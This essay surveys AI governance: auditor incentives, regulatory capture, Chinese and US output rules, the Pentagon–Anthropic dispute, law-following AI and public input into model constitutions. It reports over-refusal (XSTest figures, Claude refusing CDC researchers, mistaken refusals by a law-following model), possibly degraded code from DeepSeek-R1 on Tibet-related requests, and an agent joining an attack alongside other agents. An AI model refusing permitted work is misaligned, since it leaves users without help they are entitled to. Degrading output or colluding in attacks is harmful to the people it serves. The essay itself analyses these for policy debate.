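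California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection against lawsuits over harm its models caused. Because developers would value that protection, the private bodies would have had reason to compete by making certification easy to get. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, to which people could report auditors' misconduct.

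A market of this kind can fail without any bribery if companies choose their own examiner. Suppose a model ought to fail, and each of five honest examiners has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the government assigns one at random, the model has a 10 percent chance of passing. If the company can get informal opinions from all five and hire the most favourable, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent.

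An examiner may also fear losing a client. Suppose it has n clients that pay the same fee. If it fails a client's model, it loses that client. If it passes a dangerous model and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all n clients. Passing the model is therefore more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 1/n. An accountant with 100 clients would take the risk only if that chance were below 1 percent, but an examiner with four frontier developers as clients would take it if the chance were below 25 percent. There are very few frontier developers, so the fear of losing a licence deters their examiners much less than it deters accountants.

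The experiment with Indian factories suggests assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. Guha and colleagues also favour a public body that inspects the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Research suggests its inspections have improved audits, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022. Accountants also have detailed standards that inspectors can apply.

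Alignment has no such standards, which makes the first step of the scheme the hardest. A government can judge a private regulator of car safety by counting accidents, but it can't wait for a few AI catastrophes to learn which regulator was too lenient. It would have to judge AI regulators by their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped they would provide.

### The case that the companies are capturing regulation

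Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own rules to serve itself and not the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies influence what problems officials consider important, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The interviews record what specialists believe and don't measure how often each method succeeds.

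Critics can accept that Amodei sincerely fears the dangers he describes and still object that his proposed rules suit Anthropic. His June proposal would require a qualified third party to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic already tests for such risks and works with outside evaluators, so much of its current practice would become the legal standard, and rivals would have to catch up. The list omits market power, though a few companies' control of the technology is also a public concern. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and said it intended to spend substantial funds supporting its policy proposals.

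Guha and colleagues describe an example from a smaller industry. Pymetrics, a hiring software company, built a tool for auditing algorithms, then worked with a political consultancy to win support for New York City's law on audits of hiring software. The consultancy recruited seven cosponsors and a network of local groups to speak for the bill. The law may still protect job applicants, but Pymetrics, which sold the software that the law regulates, helped create the demand for audits.

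Political spending on AI is much larger. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. An opposing group, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes many state rules and wants a national framework. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who in November co-wrote the company's proposal to limit superintelligence.

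These sums make the charge of capture more plausible, but they also show that the industry is divided over what it wants. Most of the money comes from opponents of the stricter rules that Anthropic supports. The specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. Critics who worry only about companies that ask for regulation will miss much of the industry's influence.

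### Whom the rules burden most

The companies reply that the rules they are asking for would apply mostly to themselves. California's revenue test limits the heaviest duties to larger developers, and the FRONTIER Act exempts anyone who trains below its compute threshold. A start-up that builds a medical product on someone else's model would face none of these duties. If an agency could block a release, the developers of the most capable models would also lose the most from each delay.

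This answers the charge for most start-ups. It is less convincing for a company that has just become large enough for the rules to apply. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 4 percent for one just above California's limit of $500 million. The leaders would gain some protection from their nearest challengers, even though smaller companies were exempt. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue grows, or by funding the tests with a fee proportional to revenue.

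Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. A company can withdraw a closed model that fails a later test, but no one can recall published weights. A rule that lets the government reverse a release may therefore prevent open releases altogether, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models. The rule may still be justified, because irreversible release is also a real safety problem. But officials should hear from open-weight developers and independent researchers before they accept the closed companies' account of what is feasible.

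### Power in the hands of the state

Strong regulation is also dangerous, because an agency that decides who may train or release frontier models could favour the government's allies, punish its critics or reserve the best systems for the state. Amodei accepts this. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given full control of AI, and wants checks on both. Highly capable AI could help a government monitor its citizens in detail or run an army of drones that would follow unlawful orders.

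A government can pressure a developer even without a licensing law. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials could have pressed the same demand harder if they had also had the power to block Anthropic's next model.

How much power regulation gives the state depends on the instrument. A disclosure law gives officials information but few ways to punish a company they dislike. A licensing agency can decide whether a company survives. International limits on chips would give states even more power, because those that ran the monitored facilities would control nearly all the computing power for frontier models. If those states exempted their own military projects, the limits would widen the gap between the state and everyone else.

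Amodei would limit the power to block a model to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Courts could require an agency to give written reasons, and a short deadline for decisions would stop it from blocking a model by doing nothing. Public money for independent evaluators would let a court hear from experts who work for neither side.

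These protections work best when the law contains a clear standard. A judge can easily tell whether a company missed a 15-day deadline, but it is much harder to review an agency's finding that a model is too likely to escape human control. There is no accepted test of alignment, so a power to block misaligned models must leave much to officials' judgment, which makes favouritism hard to detect.

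## Whose instructions and values the models should follow

Before officials can call a model misaligned, someone has to decide whose wishes it should follow. Suppose a property company uses a frontier model as a chatbot for its tenants, and a tenant asks whether she can withhold rent until the heating works. She wants an honest answer, but the company wants her to pay. The law may allow her to withhold the rent, and the public may want every tenant to get the same advice. The model's developer may also have its own policy on legal questions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, settles many such conflicts with a ranking that OpenAI itself chose. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the business using the model, then the user's.

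Researchers' definitions of alignment can conflict too. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes between doing tasks reliably, having good effects on society, and avoiding an AI takeover. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation, but people who fear a takeover may object that it also makes a dangerous system more competent. If a law required "alignment" without defining it, companies could choose reliability, which their customers already pay for.

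### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The table applies them to the case of a man who has lost a lot of money gambling and asks his AI assistant to find him a betting site.

| Target | What the assistant would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Name any betting site | It may take his words too literally |
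| Expressed intentions | Find a licensed site with good odds, because that is what he means | He may intend something harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Offer the bets he usually makes | His behaviour may reflect addiction |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he were rational and knew his likely losses | Someone has to guess what that is |
| Interests | Steer him away from gambling | What is good for him may be unfair to others |
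| Values | Weigh his freedom against the harm to him and his family | People disagree about values |

The first two targets give the user the most control, while the last two let someone else overrule the user for the user's own good or other people's. Gabriel prefers principles based on values because they can combine the other targets. For example, an assistant could follow its user's intentions unless doing so would harm someone else.

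He also doubts that developers can perfect a training method first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a score, so it may be better suited to moral theories that add up benefits than to theories based on rights that nobody may violate.

### Choosing values by a fair procedure

Gabriel argues that even if philosophers found the true moral theory, they couldn't persuade everyone of it, and building it into AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore wants a fair way to choose principles, and considers three methods.

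One approach is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already accept, such as human rights. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, companies had written the largest share of them, and countries in Africa and South America had little part in them.

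Another approach is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control, and might require it to benefit the worst-off most. Since nobody can forget who they are, someone still has to work out what these imaginary people would choose.

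The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. This can fail even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups vote on how a model should respond to a risky medical question. The first prefers answering to warning, and warning to refusing. The second prefers warning, then refusing, then answering. The third prefers refusing, then answering, then warning. Two-thirds of voters then prefer answering to warning, two-thirds prefer warning to refusing, and two-thirds prefer refusing to answering. If the groups vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

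Großmann accepts that a fair process is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that the problem then becomes how to define the process. He adds that AI may change the values it is supposed to follow. For instance, people who talk to AI agents every day may gradually accept giving the agents more authority.

His reply is correct, but it applies to governments too. Every election system has such problems, and people accept the results partly because they can vote again. People could accept a procedure for AI for the same reason if they could revise its results, which is harder when the developer alone controls the training.

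### Rules that reach into training

Governments have begun to tell developers what their models should output, and China's rules go furthest. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the model, for example by further training.

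A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical limits for this. Developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of another set about subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Developers therefore have to filter the data, train the model to refuse some questions, and teach it acceptable answers to others, because a model that refused every political question would not comply.

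The known side effect is that users lose information, including users abroad if the developer publishes the weights. A suspected side effect is less secure code. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary tests, but in 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training to meet Chinese rules might have caused this unintentionally, but could not establish the cause.

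The US government uses its purchasing power instead. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, including popes and the American founders.

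To comply with the order, a developer may have to change its instructions to the model or the examples that human raters prefer, though it can comply partly by disclosing them. The order's two requirements, truthfulness and neutrality, can conflict. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), by Suyash Fulay and colleagues, found that reward models, which score answers during training, tended to favour left-leaning political statements after being trained to prefer true statements to false ones. Correcting this tendency might make a model less truthful, though that is only a suspicion. Companies may also apply the government's idea of neutrality to all their customers, because maintaining a separate model is expensive.

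Safety laws can require models to withhold help. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that prevents content about suicide and self-harm and includes referring users to crisis services. A developer can meet such duties by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter that blocks the answer.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. Newer models do better, but in 2025 Anthropic's commercial model still refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. A stricter filter might also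 make a person in crisis stop talking to the chatbot without seeking help elsewhere, though it is hard to measure how often this happens.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) expect software to take over this work. Their "Inspector" would check an AI system against the rules, and their "Mechanic" would repair any violation, for example by retraining the model, editing it or making it unlearn something. The cycle would repeat until the system passed, which might never happen if two countries' rules conflict. If China requires a model to refuse a historical question and an American agency requires a truthful answer, no single version can satisfy both.

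### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also object to restrictions that a developer chose itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic. The contract terms for the department's use of Claude had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance under those terms, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

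Anthropic argued that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also said AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

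On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

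Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results because they applied different laws.

| Court | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, August 27 | For Anthropic | The government punished the company for its criticism, gave it no hearing beforehand, and used a law about sabotage by an "adversary" without grounds |
| Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), September 25 | For the government, 2–1 | A different law covers risks from "any person", so the department did not need to show a hostile motive |

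Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

The two courts also saw the restrictions differently. The California court found that the limits on the department's use of Claude were purely contractual, because Anthropic can't enforce them technically or directly see how the military uses Claude. The appeals court emphasised Claude's training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to do work that the contract allowed.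 Steptoe says the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC.

Both findings can be true. A contract restricts the people who use a model, but training makes the model itself refuse some requests, and a buyer can't easily tell in advance which ones. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's order did.

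Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, so its warning about reliability carries weight. A company has no special authority on whether the law gives Americans enough protection from surveillance, which is a political question. But it may decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and customers who disagree can buy from another company.

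The dispute is still in court. The California ruling blocks the broader ban, and other agencies may still use Claude, but the appeals court's ruling lets the department keep it out of its own contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

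### Law-following AI

Some legal scholars want models to follow the law even when a customer or developer instructs otherwise. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains that such agents would refuse illegal actions even when these served the person instructing them. The idea comes from the law on human agents, who remain responsible for their own crimes even when following orders, as when an employee forges documents for a manager.

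This would join regulation and alignment, because a legislature could change how models behave by changing the law, without negotiating with each developer. Hacking is already a crime, so a law-following agent should have refused to join the attack on Hugging Face whatever its "peers" were doing. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes the legal scholar John Nay, who wants the target of alignment to be "democratically endorsed law". In a democracy, that would partly answer Gabriel's request for a fair procedure. Regulators would still need to check whether a model really follows the law, which is as hard to certify as alignment to any other target.

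The proposal matters most for government. Soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and a leader who replaced them with obedient software would remove that check. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause is weaker because it leaves the department to judge what is lawful, whereas a law-following model would also make that judgment itself.

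Such a model would also refuse some lawful orders by mistake, which the appeals court said the military could reasonably fear. Suppose 100 of a million orders are unlawful, and the model refuses 99 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the lawful ones. It would refuse 99 unlawful orders and about 5,000 lawful ones, so about 98 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. A quick appeal to a human lawyer could correct many of these mistakes, but not during a battle.

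Another difficulty is that often no law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. In surveillance, for example, an official can lawfully look up public records about one person, but an agent could combine such records on millions of people. A law-following agent would have no reason to refuse unless the legislature had restricted this. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, and nobody has settled how to apply that test to a model.

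Laws can also be unjust. A law-following model need not do everything the law permits, so a developer could add further limits. But in a country that bans criticism of its rulers, the model would help to enforce the ban. In *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, O'Keefe suggested that AI should follow a defined set of rules and not necessarily every law. A designer could then leave out censorship laws, but someone would have to choose the rules, and the developer could regain the power that the proposal was meant to limit.

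Countries' laws also contradict each other. The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on Cuba and Iran. An AI agent that handles purchasing for a European company might therefore break EU law by rejecting a supplier because of American sanctions, and violate the sanctions by accepting it. The agent could follow the law where its user is, but many companies operate in both the EU and the United States. It could also stop and ask a lawyer, which is safer but gives up much of the benefit of using an agent.

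### Asking the public

Developers can also ask people directly which principles a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how AI should behave and to add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

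Polis grouped people who voted alike and found two main groups. The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. The usual score for this multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. Suppose one group has 80 percent of the participants. A statement supported by 95 percent of this group and 30 percent of the smaller one has 82 percent support overall but a score of 0.29. A statement supported by 70 percent of the larger group and 75 percent of the smaller one has 71 percent support overall but a score of 0.53. The second statement therefore ranks higher by this score, although the first would win an ordinary vote. Großmann's point about procedures applies here, since the scoring rule can matter as much as the votes.

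The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models.

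The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them similarly for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability. So public input did not make the model noticeably less capable, and may have made it fairer. But this was one pair of fairly small models, and the researchers also influenced the result because they had to edit the public's statements into a form suitable for training.

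The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. The company took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, for the constitution of Claude 3 in 2024. A law could give such exercises more influence by requiring developers to explain publicly why they rejected a widely supported principle. A worldwide version would be harder to run because, with more groups, at least one is more likely to reject any given statement. The principles that survive may be too general to settle a dispute like the one over military use.
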